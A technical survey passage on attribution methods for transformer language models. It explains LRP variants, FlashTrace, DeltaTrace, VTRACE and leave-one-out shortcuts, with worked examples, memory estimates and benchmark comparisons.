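**Attention products.** An attention head multiplies each weight by a value and adds up the products. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and 10, the products are 4 and 2 and the output is 6. The linear rule divides a relevance of 6 into 4 and 2, and each of these must then be split between a weight and its value. Applying the general formula to both factors would give each the full amount and double the total. AttnLRP gives each factor half, so the first weight and its value get 2 each, and the second weight and its value get 1 each. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give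 the same split, because the product is zero unless both factors are present. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys, and to the feed-forward blocks in Llama models, which multiply two lists together.

**Normalization.** AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, so each number keeps its own relevance. In the example with (3, 4), the 3 gets all of the 0.849 and the 4 gets none. Ali and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as a practical fix, and their method is now called CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from the straight-line approximation by taking the slope at zero instead of at the actual input.

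### Running the rules as a gradient

A change of variable turns these rules into a slightly modified gradient, so they don't need special software. If G is an activation's relevance divided by the activation, the linear rule becomes Gᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Gⱼ, which is the ordinary chain rule. The softmax rule also becomes the ordinary softmax gradient, and only three operations differ from the ordinary backward pass.

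| Operation | Factor in an ordinary gradient | Factor in AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Function f(z) of one number | slope, f′(z) | ratio, f(z)/z |
| Product a × b, going back to a | b | b/2 |
| Normalization x/g(x) | slope, including the effect of x on g | 1/g(x) |

At the end, the program multiplies each token's embedding by its altered gradient and sums the products to get the token's score. Llama 2's linear layers have no bias terms, so its AttnLRP scores differ from input-times-gradient scores only because of these three changes and the negligible ε.

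LXT, the software package described in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, works this way. It patches the model's code, and the user then runs a normal forward and backward pass in PyTorch. The same multiplication at an inner layer gives the relevance of each neuron there. The original 2024 code instead replaced the backward step of each operation with a custom function. LXT still offers this method, but its documentation describes it as slower. The documentation also warns that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so a company would need to check whether it may use LRP in a product.

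### The 2024 tests

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on three kinds of language model. Llama 2 generates text one token at a time. Mixtral 8x7B does too, but it uses a softmax to route each token to a few of its feed-forward blocks, known as experts. Flan-T5-XL processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another.

For Llama 2, the table shows the area between the two deletion curves described earlier, computed on 4,000 random samples from each dataset. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, it shows how often the highest-scored token was in the marked answer. The number in parentheses is the overlap between all positively scored tokens and that answer. Higher values are better for all three measures.

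| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
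| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AttnLRP makes only three changes to the gradient used in input-times-gradient, yet it performs much better. It also beats integrated gradients, which used 20 forward and backward passes here. That is the low end of the usual range, and more steps might have helped. Gradient-weighted rollout multiplies each attention table by its gradient before combining the layers. It finds the answer almost as often as AttnLRP, but it also gives positive scores to many irrelevant tokens.

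CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the values. Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's, one group at a time. On Wikipedia, the attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the rule for products in the feed-forward blocks raised it to 10.93. On Mixtral, the same two changes raised the hit rate from 0.50 to 0.70 and then 0.78, and a rule for the routing step raised it to 0.96. AttnLRP's advantage on Mixtral therefore comes largely from operations outside attention. Ali and colleagues did not discuss these operations when they proposed CP-LRP in 2022, so the comparison depends partly on how Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them.

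In the question-answering tests, Achtibat and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly. They also assumed that the model relied only on the marked answer, which they acknowledge is not quite true.

### What later work has changed

These results are from 2024 and cover models from 2022 and 2023. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025), by a different group, found that AttnLRP also outperformed integrated gradients on a newer model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. In similar deletion tests, AttnLRP scored 3.73 on film reviews and 3.16 on Wikipedia, while integrated gradients scored 1.77 and 1.68.

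Other findings are less favorable. For example, AttnLRP came last on the deletion test in Liang and colleagues' HotpotQA comparison. When answers involve long reasoning, much of the relevance can go to the model's own reasoning tokens instead of the prompt. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports closer agreement with leave-one-out when attention weights are treated as constants in the middle and later layers, as in CP-LRP.

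*HiLRP* (2026) measured how much relevance the two attention rules preserve in image models. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the total, while CP-LRP kept 0.82, but AttnLRP was better at locating the relevant part of the image on one of the models. A user who only wants a ranking may prefer AttnLRP, but its scores are not shares of the output in the way the three-neuron example suggests.

The rules also leave out information about word order. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that when a model adds position information to the embeddings, ignoring the relevance of that information breaks conservation. For models that add it inside the attention step, the paper constructs a task that depends only on position and shows that the existing rules cannot explain it faithfully. It proposes tracking the relevance of positions separately and adding it to the tokens' scores.

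Model support is uneven too. LXT lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2 as working, but lists Qwen 3's scores as skewed toward the first token. Researchers have still adopted the rules for other purposes. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's scores during text generation, and *RelP* (2025) and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) apply related backward rules to a model's components.

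### Fitting the backward pass into memory

Gradient checkpointing keeps a backward pass from needing too much memory. The saving depends on how many hidden states the program stores as checkpoints, because in the simplest scheme it recomputes the activations of all the layers between two checkpoints at once.

Suppose a model has N layers, the program keeps k checkpoints, and each checkpoint and each layer's activations take one unit of memory. Peak memory is then k + N/k units, which is smallest when k is the square root of N. With 80 layers, the program would hold about 9 checkpoints and the activations of 9 recomputed layers, or 18 units instead of 80. A model four times as deep would need only twice this memory. Achtibat and colleagues give this square-root growth in a table but call it logarithmic in their text. LXT's documentation also gives the square root.

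In a real transformer, the activations inside a layer take much more space than a checkpoint. In the 70-billion-parameter example with 5,000 tokens, a hidden state takes 82 MB. The table below uses an estimate of 20 times that size, or 1.6 GB per layer, for the queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations. This is about right for a Llama-style model of this size. An attention table adds 3.2 GB per layer if the program stores it. These figures exclude the 140 GB of weights.

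| What the program keeps | Forward passes | Memory without attention tables | Memory with attention tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 1 | 131 GB | 387 GB |
| Hidden state at every ninth layer | 2 | 15 GB | 44 GB |
| Hidden state at every layer | 2 | 8 GB | 11 GB |
| Hidden state at every ninth layer, recomputed in two stages | 3 | 3 GB | 6 GB |

If the program keeps every hidden state, it has to recompute only one layer at a time, so it uses less memory than if it keeps every ninth one. The last option first recomputes the nine hidden states of a stretch, then recomputes the layers in that stretch one by one. It needs memory for about 18 hidden states and the intermediate activations of a single layer, but it requires a third forward pass.

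Each extra forward pass takes 7×10¹⁴ operations. A checkpointed explanation with two forward passes and one backward pass takes 2.1×10¹⁵ operations, 50% more than one without checkpointing, or about seven seconds at an A100's nominal peak speed. The checkpointed explanation takes a sixteenth of the computation of leave-one-out with 50 sources, and less than a thousandth of that of AtMan with one run per token.

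Checkpointing cannot solve the memory problem of attention tables in long texts. At 50,000 tokens, all 80 hidden states take 66 GB and the other activations of one layer take 16 GB, but that layer's attention table takes 320 GB, so rebuilding even one layer would overflow several GPUs. A forward pass that builds the whole table needs that memory too, so the backward pass is not the main cause.

Fused attention avoids storing the table during both the forward and backward passes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured peak memory in a training run, which also needs both passes. An optimized attention routine reduced peak memory from 21.1 to 20.1 GB at 1,024 tokens and from 28.1 to 22.5 GB at 4,096 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the plain version ran out of memory, while the optimized one needed 25.5 GB.

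AttnLRP can use fused attention because it uses the ordinary softmax gradient. The fused routine computes the gradients as usual, and the program only has to rescale them afterward, which doesn't require the attention table. The program halves the gradient for the values, which pass through one product, and quarters the gradients for the queries and keys, which pass through two.

In the 2024 test, AttnLRP ran without fused attention and ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. If the weights were spread evenly over the four 40 GB cards, each card had only about 5 GB free. At 4,096 tokens, one attention table and its gradient take 4.3 GB, and the hidden states of a card's 20 layers take another 1.3 GB. With fused attention, the same estimate comes to less than 3 GB per card, so the explanation might well have fit.

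### Rules that don't depend on the architecture

LXT needs a separate patch for each model family. Lee and colleagues point out that AttnLRP needed manual changes even between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Researchers working with less common models have to write their own patches. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), for example, adapted LRP to three models of cell biology and chose the most faithful combination of rules for each.

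DynamicLRP, which Lee and colleagues released in December 2025, attaches its rules to elementary operations instead of layers. PyTorch already records every addition, multiplication and reshaping in a graph so that it can compute gradients. New architectures mostly rearrange the same operations, so a rule written once can work for many architectures. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP handled all but one of 31,465 recorded steps in 15 models, including image and speech models.

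PyTorch keeps only the values it needs to compute gradients. For an addition, c = a + b, both gradients are 1, so it discards a and b. But DynamicLRP needs them, because it divides the relevance of c in proportion to their absolute values. It creates a placeholder, which Lee and colleagues call a promise, and continues toward the input until it reaches values that PyTorch has kept. It then recomputes a and b from these values, divides the relevance and passes it along the path it has just searched. It also saves the path, so later explanations of the same model can skip the search.

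Part of this work comes from the choice of rule. Suppose c = a + b, with a = 3 and b = −1, and c has a relevance of 2. DynamicLRP assigns 1.5 to a and 0.5 to b, while AttnLRP's linear rule assigns 3 to a and −1 to b. In its gradient form, AttnLRP's rule passes G through the addition unchanged, so this step doesn't require the values of a and b.

The promises take extra time because some operations run twice, and extra memory because the recovered values must be kept until the relevance reaches them. In Flan-T5-large, 14 percent of the recorded steps needed a promise, compared with 29 percent in a small vision transformer. Lee and colleagues prove upper limits on the overhead and report that the method stays efficient at a billion parameters, though that is still far below the 70 billion at which memory is tightest.

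DynamicLRP also loses some accuracy on Llama 3.2. It scored 3.18 on film reviews and 2.59 on Wikipedia, which is 15 and 18 percent below AttnLRP. Lee and colleagues think it scored lower because it spreads relevance over more tokens, while the test gives higher scores when relevance is concentrated on a few. On SQuAD v2 with BERT, an older and smaller language model, DynamicLRP did better than AttnLRP. Its highest-scored token was within the model's chosen answer 99 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for AttnLRP.

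autoLRP, a 2026 package by Waleed Alasad, also works on elementary operations and includes AttnLRP's rules as a preset. It leaves the model's code alone, but it replaces fused attention with ordinary operations and so brings back the 3.2 GB attention table in every layer of the 5,000-token example.

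## Explaining long reasoning and long answers in one pass

Explaining an answer one token at a time becomes slow when a model first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. Pan and colleagues estimated that integrated gradients would take ten hours in such a case. They also found that much of the score goes to the model's own reasoning, so the explanation shows little about the prompt's influence on the answer.

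### How reasoning absorbs the scores

Suppose someone asks the library model what they owe for a book that is three days late. The model writes "Late books cost ten cents a day, so three days cost 30 cents" and then answers "30 cents". If leave-one-out deletes the fee sentence from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, the model can still copy the answer from the reasoning. The answer stays almost as probable as before, so the fee sentence scores close to zero. Methods that use the model's internals have a similar problem, since the attention heads that help produce "30" attend mostly to the reasoning.

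Pan and colleagues show this with a task that requires following a value through a chain of variable assignments. When Qwen3 8B, an open model, answered immediately, the attribution recovered 26 percent of the relevant input tokens. When the model reasoned first, recovery fell below 10 percent. These figures come from a single example, and the paper names AttnLRP as the method in one place and leave-one-out in another. They illustrate the effect but are weak evidence of its usual size.

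A common workaround is to drop the scores on generated tokens and keep only those on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores everything the prompt contributed through the reasoning. Their framework, CAGE, usually works with whole sentences. For each generated sentence, it uses an existing attribution method to score the influence of every earlier sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1.

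For example, suppose the reasoning sentence gets 0.9 of its score from the fee sentence and 0.1 from the parking sentence. The answer gets 0.8 from the reasoning and 0.1 directly from each of those two sentences. If the user drops the reasoning's score, the fee and parking sentences tie at 0.1. CAGE instead splits the 0.8 between them in proportion to their contributions to the reasoning, so the fee sentence gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the parking sentence gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

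With more sentences, CAGE multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. If A is the table of direct scores and I is the identity matrix, the total is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The series ends by itself because a sentence can only depend on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tried CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It improved deletion scores in every comparison in their main tables, by an average of 16 percent on short math problems and 11 percent on two other datasets. They also report an average gain of 40 percent in coverage, the fraction of necessary sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. Coverage favors methods that spread their scores evenly, so the deletion results are better evidence.

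CAGE needs scores for every generated sentence. Removal methods can compute them all from the same passes, as AtMan does for every output token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which removes each prompt sentence and reasoning step once, records the change in the log-probability of every later step, and fits a linear model to these changes. A 20-sentence prompt and 200 reasoning steps take about 220 passes, which is still a lot of computation when the text is long. On a set of school math problems, AttriCoT beat an earlier masking method by as much as 15 to 30 percent, depending on the model.

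### One score for a whole span

FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scores an entire span of output at once. It extends Information Flow Routes (IFR), a 2024 method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita that uses vectors from the forward pass rather than gradients.

In each attention head, source token j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to the vector of output token i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is the source's value vector after the head's output matrix. IFR measures how much of the updated vector t a contribution c accounts for. This measure is the proximity,

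Prox(c, t) = max(0, ‖t‖ − ‖t − c‖),

where ‖t‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in t. If t is (4, 2) and c is (3, 0), taking c away leaves (1, 2). The size drops from 6 to 3, so the proximity is 3. A contribution of (−1, 0) gets zero, because taking it away would make the vector larger. Since no score can be negative, neither IFR nor FlashTrace can show that part of the prompt made the answer less likely.

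IFR has to compute a proximity for every pair of source and output tokens. FlashTrace first adds up the vectors of all the output tokens and then computes one proximity per source. The source's contribution to this sum is

Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the weight of output token i and starts at 1. The value vector vⱼ is the same for every output token, so the program can add up the attention weights first and multiply the vector once. For example, if three output tokens put weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on a source, the program multiplies the source's vector by 0.9. With 5,000 output tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each source takes about 9,100 additions and multiplications per head. Multiplying the vector separately for every output token would take 20 million.

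FlashTrace repeats this in every head and layer, normalizes the scores within each layer and adds them up. One limitation is that it assigns these scores to positions in the text. By the upper layers, the vector at the word "cents" may contain information from the whole sentence, but FlashTrace still assigns the score to "cents".

### When output vectors cancel

Adding the output vectors loses information if they point in opposite directions. Suppose two output tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) after attention. Source A contributes (2, 0) to the first, source B contributes (−2, 0) to the second, and source C contributes (0, 0.5) to each. The rest of each vector was there before attention.

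| Source | Sum of proximities to each token | Proximity to the summed vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The summed vector is (0, 2), which attributes everything to C and nothing to A or B, even though A and B were each the largest contributor to one of the tokens.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, so complete cancellation is unlikely. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report no harm from it in their experiments. They also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately, on 100 questions from MoreHopQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. The exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds and had a RISE score of 0.116. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, about a sixteenth of the time, and scored 0.128, about 10 percent worse. Its MAS score was 6 percent worse. These losses are small for the time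 saved, at least on questions about named people and works, where the evidence is in a few clear places. Pan and colleagues warn that FlashTrace spreads its scores too thinly when many tokens each contribute a little, and that it can give formatting tokens too much credit.

### Tracing scores back through the reasoning

To deal with absorption, FlashTrace runs the calculation again with the reasoning as the target. Each reasoning token is weighted by the score it received in the first round. The final prompt scores are

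w = w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀ w⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁ w⁽²⁾ + …,

where w⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the prompt scores from round k and ρₖ is the share of the total that went to the reasoning in that round.

Suppose the first round gives the fee sentence 0.05, the rest of the prompt 0.05 and the reasoning 0.90. The second round explains the reasoning and gives the same three parts 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The fee sentence then gets 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.59 and the rest of the prompt gets 0.23. The remaining 0.18 stays on the reasoning unless a further round, or hop, divides it. This calculation is close to CAGE's sum over paths, but it merges the reasoning tokens in each round and stops early. The main experiments use one hop.

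The hops seem to matter less than Pan and colleagues suggest when they write that recursion significantly improves faithfulness. On MoreHopQA, the RISE score was 0.127 without hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. MAS improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop. The first hop did move some of the attribution from the reasoning back to the prompt, but the deletion test depends only on how the prompt tokens are ranked, which hardly changes if the answer and the reasoning draw on the same passages.

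Hops may be more useful in multi-turn conversations with software agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces text through such conversations, and recursive tracing improved the results of every scoring method in its tests, including one that only compares the meaning of two pieces of text, without using the model's internals.

### How fast FlashTrace is

The speed gains are largest on long outputs. Pan and colleagues timed the methods on five 80 GB GPUs with a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token output. FlashTrace finished in under 20 seconds, while IFR, the fastest of the older methods in that test, took more than 38 minutes.

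FlashTrace's speed advantage almost disappears when answers are short. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR took 12.7 and AttnLRP took only 2.6. FlashTrace was much more faithful than AttnLRP in that test, with a RISE score of 0.025 against 0.232.

The long-output test also made AttnLRP look slower than it has to be, because Pan and colleagues ran each older method once per output token and averaged the results. IFR needs these separate runs because the proximity to a sum differs from the sum of the proximities. AttnLRP can get the same ranking from a single backward pass that starts at the sum of the output logits. The speedup of more than 130 times is therefore a gain over IFR, and does not show that backward methods are slow on long answers.

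FlashTrace had lower deletion scores than the older methods on most tasks, though not always by much. On competition math, its RISE score was 0.348, compared with 0.354 for IFR. On 133 Python exercises, where the target was the code the model wrote, FlashTrace scored 0.013 and IFR scored 0.707. No other task had a gap nearly that large, so this one may not be typical of code in general. The main retrieval tests used prompts of only 1,024 tokens, and the follow-up tests on HotpotQA went up to 4,096, so the evidence that FlashTrace handles long answers is stronger than the evidence that it handles long prompts.

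When FlashTrace stored the attention weights it needs, a 4-billion-parameter model used 35.4 GiB of memory on a 2,048-token text. Recomputing each layer's attention weights when needed reduced memory use to 13.4 GiB but increased the running time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds.

### Dividing a measured change

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, runs the model twice on the same response. The first run uses the original prompt, and the second replaces all the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text. The method explains ΔF, the difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs. One backward pass, with no need for hops, then divides ΔF among the replaced tokens.

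The response is identical in both runs, so its tokens always score zero and none of the score goes to the reasoning. However, the target has to include the reasoning for the scores to be informative. If the user chose only the words "30 cents" as the target, the model could still copy them from the reasoning in the second run, and ΔF would be close to zero. Liang and colleagues therefore explain the reasoning and the answer together in the deletion tests. The resulting scores show which parts of the prompt supported the whole response, rather than the final answer alone.

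DeltaTrace uses the secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input, instead of a gradient's slope at a single point. If z goes from 0 in the masked run to 1 in the original run, the earlier function f(z) = 1 − e^(−5z) has a secant slope of 0.993, which accounts for the full change in its output. DeltaTrace needs only each operation's values in the two runs to recover this change, while integrated gradients need many passes.

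Operations with two inputs need a rule for sharing the change. Suppose a product's factors go from (1, 2) in the masked run to (3, 5) in the original run. The product rises from 2 to 15, a change of 13. The first factor rose by 2 and the second by 3. DeltaTrace multiplies each rise by the average value of the other factor:

- first factor: 2 × 3.5 = 7
- second factor: 3 × 2 = 6

The shares add up to 13. The gradient at (3, 5) predicts a change of 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 19 because it counts the joint effect of the two changes twice. The gradient at (1, 2) predicts 7 because it omits that effect. DeltaTrace splits the joint effect equally between the two factors, which gives each its Shapley value. If the factors had started at (0, 0), each would get half of the product, as under AttnLRP's rule.

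DeltaTrace has a separate rule for softmax, because raising one attention weight lowers the others. Suppose two tokens both have raw scores of 0 in the masked run, and scores of 1.39 and 0 in the original run. The first token's weight then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The ordinary gradient, computed at the original run's scores, gives a rise of 0.22, while DeltaTrace's rule gives exactly 0.3. The rule uses only changes in the raw scores, so adding the same constant to all of them in both runs doesn't affect the explanation. AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't have this property.

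Liang and colleagues prove that if every operation accounts for its own change exactly, the token scores add up to ΔF. Tokens with positive scores made the response more likely, and those with negative scores made it less likely. A user can add up the token scores in a sentence to get its share of ΔF. Unlike leave-one-out, DeltaTrace can handle the library prompt that states the fee twice. It masks both statements together, so ΔF includes the effect of losing the fee, and the method has to assign that effect to tokens.

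The scores still depend on the prompt used for comparison, and a prompt made up largely of end-of-sequence tokens is unlike the model's normal input. The proof guarantees only the sum of the scores, and a different way of splitting the joint effects would give different token scores with the same sum.

### Working in blocks

DeltaTrace needs the attention weights from both runs. In the earlier example with 70 billion parameters and 5,000 tokens, full tables would take 6.4 GB per layer. The program instead works through small blocks, or tiles, as fused attention does. A tile of 128 by 128 weights takes 33 KB per head. The program rebuilds the weights for a tile in both runs, updates the slopes for the queries, keys and values, and reuses the space for the next tile.

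The softmax rule complicates this because it subtracts an average over a token's entire row of attention weights, and a tile contains only part of the row. DeltaTrace goes through the tiles twice, first to collect the averages and then to compute the slopes. It keeps only a few numbers per row, so the extra memory still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

With gradient checkpointing, the method runs two forward passes and one backward pass, during which it recomputes both forward passes. By the rule of 2PT operations per pass, this takes roughly 3.5×10¹⁵ operations in the same example, about a tenth of what leave-one-out needs with 50 sources.

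The method also works on models that replace some of their attention layers with a recurrent memory. Qwen3.5-9B uses Gated DeltaNet, in which each token updates a fixed-size memory that later tokens read from. DeltaTrace passes the slopes back through these updates in chunks of 64 tokens and saves the memory only at the chunk boundaries.

### Where DeltaTrace wins and loses

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that the FlashTrace team released. They also reported results for the older methods, some of which rank differently than in the FlashTrace paper. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Lower is better for RISE, and higher is better for the evidence found.

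| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find numbers for 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Find numbers for 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Find numbers for 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find 2 numbers for one key | 0.069 | 0.060 | 53% | 78% |
| Find 4 numbers for one key | 0.070 | 0.059 | 49% | 57% |
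| Find 8 numbers for one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| Follow variables, 2 steps, 3 chains | 0.132 | 0.100 | 72% | 94% |
| Follow variables, 4 steps | 0.110 | 0.101 | 68% | 71% |
| Follow variables, 6 steps | 0.122 | 0.111 | 82% | 95% |
| Follow variables, 10 steps | 0.143 | 0.140 | 83% | 91% |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75% | 85% |
| Competition math | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

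For HotpotQA, the evidence columns show how often a method found all the supporting facts. FlashTrace used one hop for the deletion test and three for finding evidence.

DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of the seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. Its largest gain over FlashTrace was on competition math. On all three tasks that ask for several keys, it did worse than FlashTrace on the deletion test, even though it found more of the planted evidence. With eight keys, its MAS score was also clearly worse, at 0.605 against FlashTrace's 0.427. For these tasks, DeltaTrace is the better choice for finding which planted sentences matter, and FlashTrace for predicting how deletion changes the response.

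The results on Qwen3.5-9B are similar. DeltaTrace had lower RISE scores than FlashTrace on 9 tasks and lower MAS scores on 12. FlashTrace had lower RISE scores on the same three tasks as before and, narrowly, on the longest variable chain. On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 96 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for FlashTrace.

The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well because the test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token, scores the same full response, and ends with the same fully masked prompt that DeltaTrace uses for comparison. FlashTrace starts from the answer and doesn't use the masked prompt. DeltaTrace's match with the test could explain some of its lead there, but not its lead in finding evidence, because the evidence-finding test doesn't mask anything.

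DeltaTrace and FlashTrace with one hop take about the same time. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.16. Peak memory was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. The model's weights account for about 16 GB of each figure, so DeltaTrace needed roughly half as much additional memory as FlashTrace.

### Images as well as text

*Tracing the Evidence* describes VTRACE, an attribution method for models that read images as well as text. The paper reports that existing methods, including FlashTrace, rank image patches too low when scoring them together with text. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but none of FlashTrace's ten highest-scored tokens came from the image.

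Part of the problem is that an image can influence an answer through many weak paths. In another example, the relevant patch showed an officer's cap, and the model's reasoning included related details. Direct attribution ranked the patch 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to second. VTRACE therefore sums every path with a formula much like CAGE's, but between individual tokens and with a factor that sets the weight given to longer paths. Without this step, its average deletion score for images and text together worsened from 0.187 to 0.273, a far larger effect than FlashTrace's hops had on MoreHopQA.

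VTRACE also adjusts the balance between image and text. It masks the whole image, then all of the text, then both, and measures how much the response's log-probability falls each time. If the drops are 2, 5 and 9, the Shapley values are (2 + 9 − 5) / 2 = 3 for the image and (5 + 9 − 2) / 2 = 6 for the text. VTRACE then scales the image scores to make up a third of the total here, which doesn't change the ranking of the image patches.

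*Tracing the Evidence* reports deletion scores 18 percent lower than the best earlier methods' across six sets of visual reasoning questions when images and text are ranked together. VTRACE builds its table of token-to-token scores once, so explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for a single span. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP used 87 GB. The table has an entry for every pair of tokens, so it holds 9 million entries at that length and 2.5 billion at 50,000 tokens.

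## Estimating removal and Shapley scores with fewer model calls

If we use deletion tests to decide which attribution is right, as in the comparison of FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, computing the scores some other way first seems roundabout. Some researchers therefore define importance as the effect of removal and look for ways to estimate it with fewer model calls or calls that need less compute.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this contributive attribution, because it looks for the text that caused a statement. Citations in a chatbot's answer are usually corroborative: they point to text that supports the statement. The two kinds of attribution can give different results when a model makes a mistake. Suppose the library model misreads the fee sentence and answers "Ten dollars a day". Nothing in the prompt supports this, so a corroborative method should return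 nothing. Removing the fee sentence would still change the answer, so a contributive method would trace the mistake to that sentence.

Leave-one-out misses information that the prompt repeats, and AtMan objects that deletion gives the model unnatural input. Liu and colleagues still accept leave-one-out as the reference and try to reduce the compute it needs.

### Four shortcuts to leave-one-out

AttriBoT combines four techniques, the first of which is key-value caching. In a model that generates text, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. When a pass leaves out sentence 30 of 50, the first 29 sentences are the same as in the original pass, so the program can reuse their keys and values and process only the last 20. Over all 50 removals, this halves the work. The results are the same apart from rounding errors.

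Hierarchical attribution scores paragraphs before sentences. For a context of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, the program removes each paragraph in turn and keeps the two with the highest scores. It then joins these two into a shorter context and runs leave-one-out on their ten sentences. The two stages take 20 passes with text removed, compared with 50 for removing every sentence in turn from the full context, and the second stage's passes are also shorter.

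Proxy modeling replaces the target model with a smaller model from the same family. The proxy takes the prompt and the target's response as input and generates no text. The method measures how much the proxy's probability for that response falls when a source is removed.

In pruning, the proxy model scores every source, the program keeps the highest-scoring ones, and the target model rescores those in a shortened context to produce the final scores.

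In the table, d is the number of sources, T the number of tokens per source, P and P′ the parameter counts of the target and the proxy, and H the number of sources per group. α is the share of sources that remain after the first stage, and β is the share of groups. The example is again a 70-billion-parameter model with 50 sources of 100 tokens each. The proxy has 8 billion parameters, each group contains five sources, and α and β are both one fifth.

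| Technique | Operations | In the example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 2PT·d(d − 1) | 3.4×10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Key-value caching | PT·d(d − 1) | 1.7×10¹⁶ | 2 |
| Hierarchical | 2PT·[(d/H)(d − H) + βd(βd − 1)] | 7.6×10¹⁵ | 4.5 |
| Pruning | 2P′T·d(d − 1) + 2PT·αd(αd − 1) | 5.2×10¹⁵ | 6.6 |
| Proxy | 2P′T·d(d − 1) | 3.9×10¹⁵ | 8.75 |

If the number of surviving groups stays fixed, the hierarchical speedup approaches H as the context grows. With enough sources, rescoring with the target model adds almost nothing to the total compute, so the speedup from pruning likewise approaches the proxy's own speedup of P/P′.

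### How close the shortcuts come

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on about 3,000 questions from three datasets, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the main target model. Two of the datasets use Wikipedia text, and the third, QASPER, contains questions about research papers in language processing.

Leave-one-out with caching ran 1.6 times as fast as without it, less than the theoretical factor of 2, and recovered nearly all of the outlier sources. The hierarchical method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with the target model's scores. The correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter proxy, which would be 70 times as fast as the target in the example.

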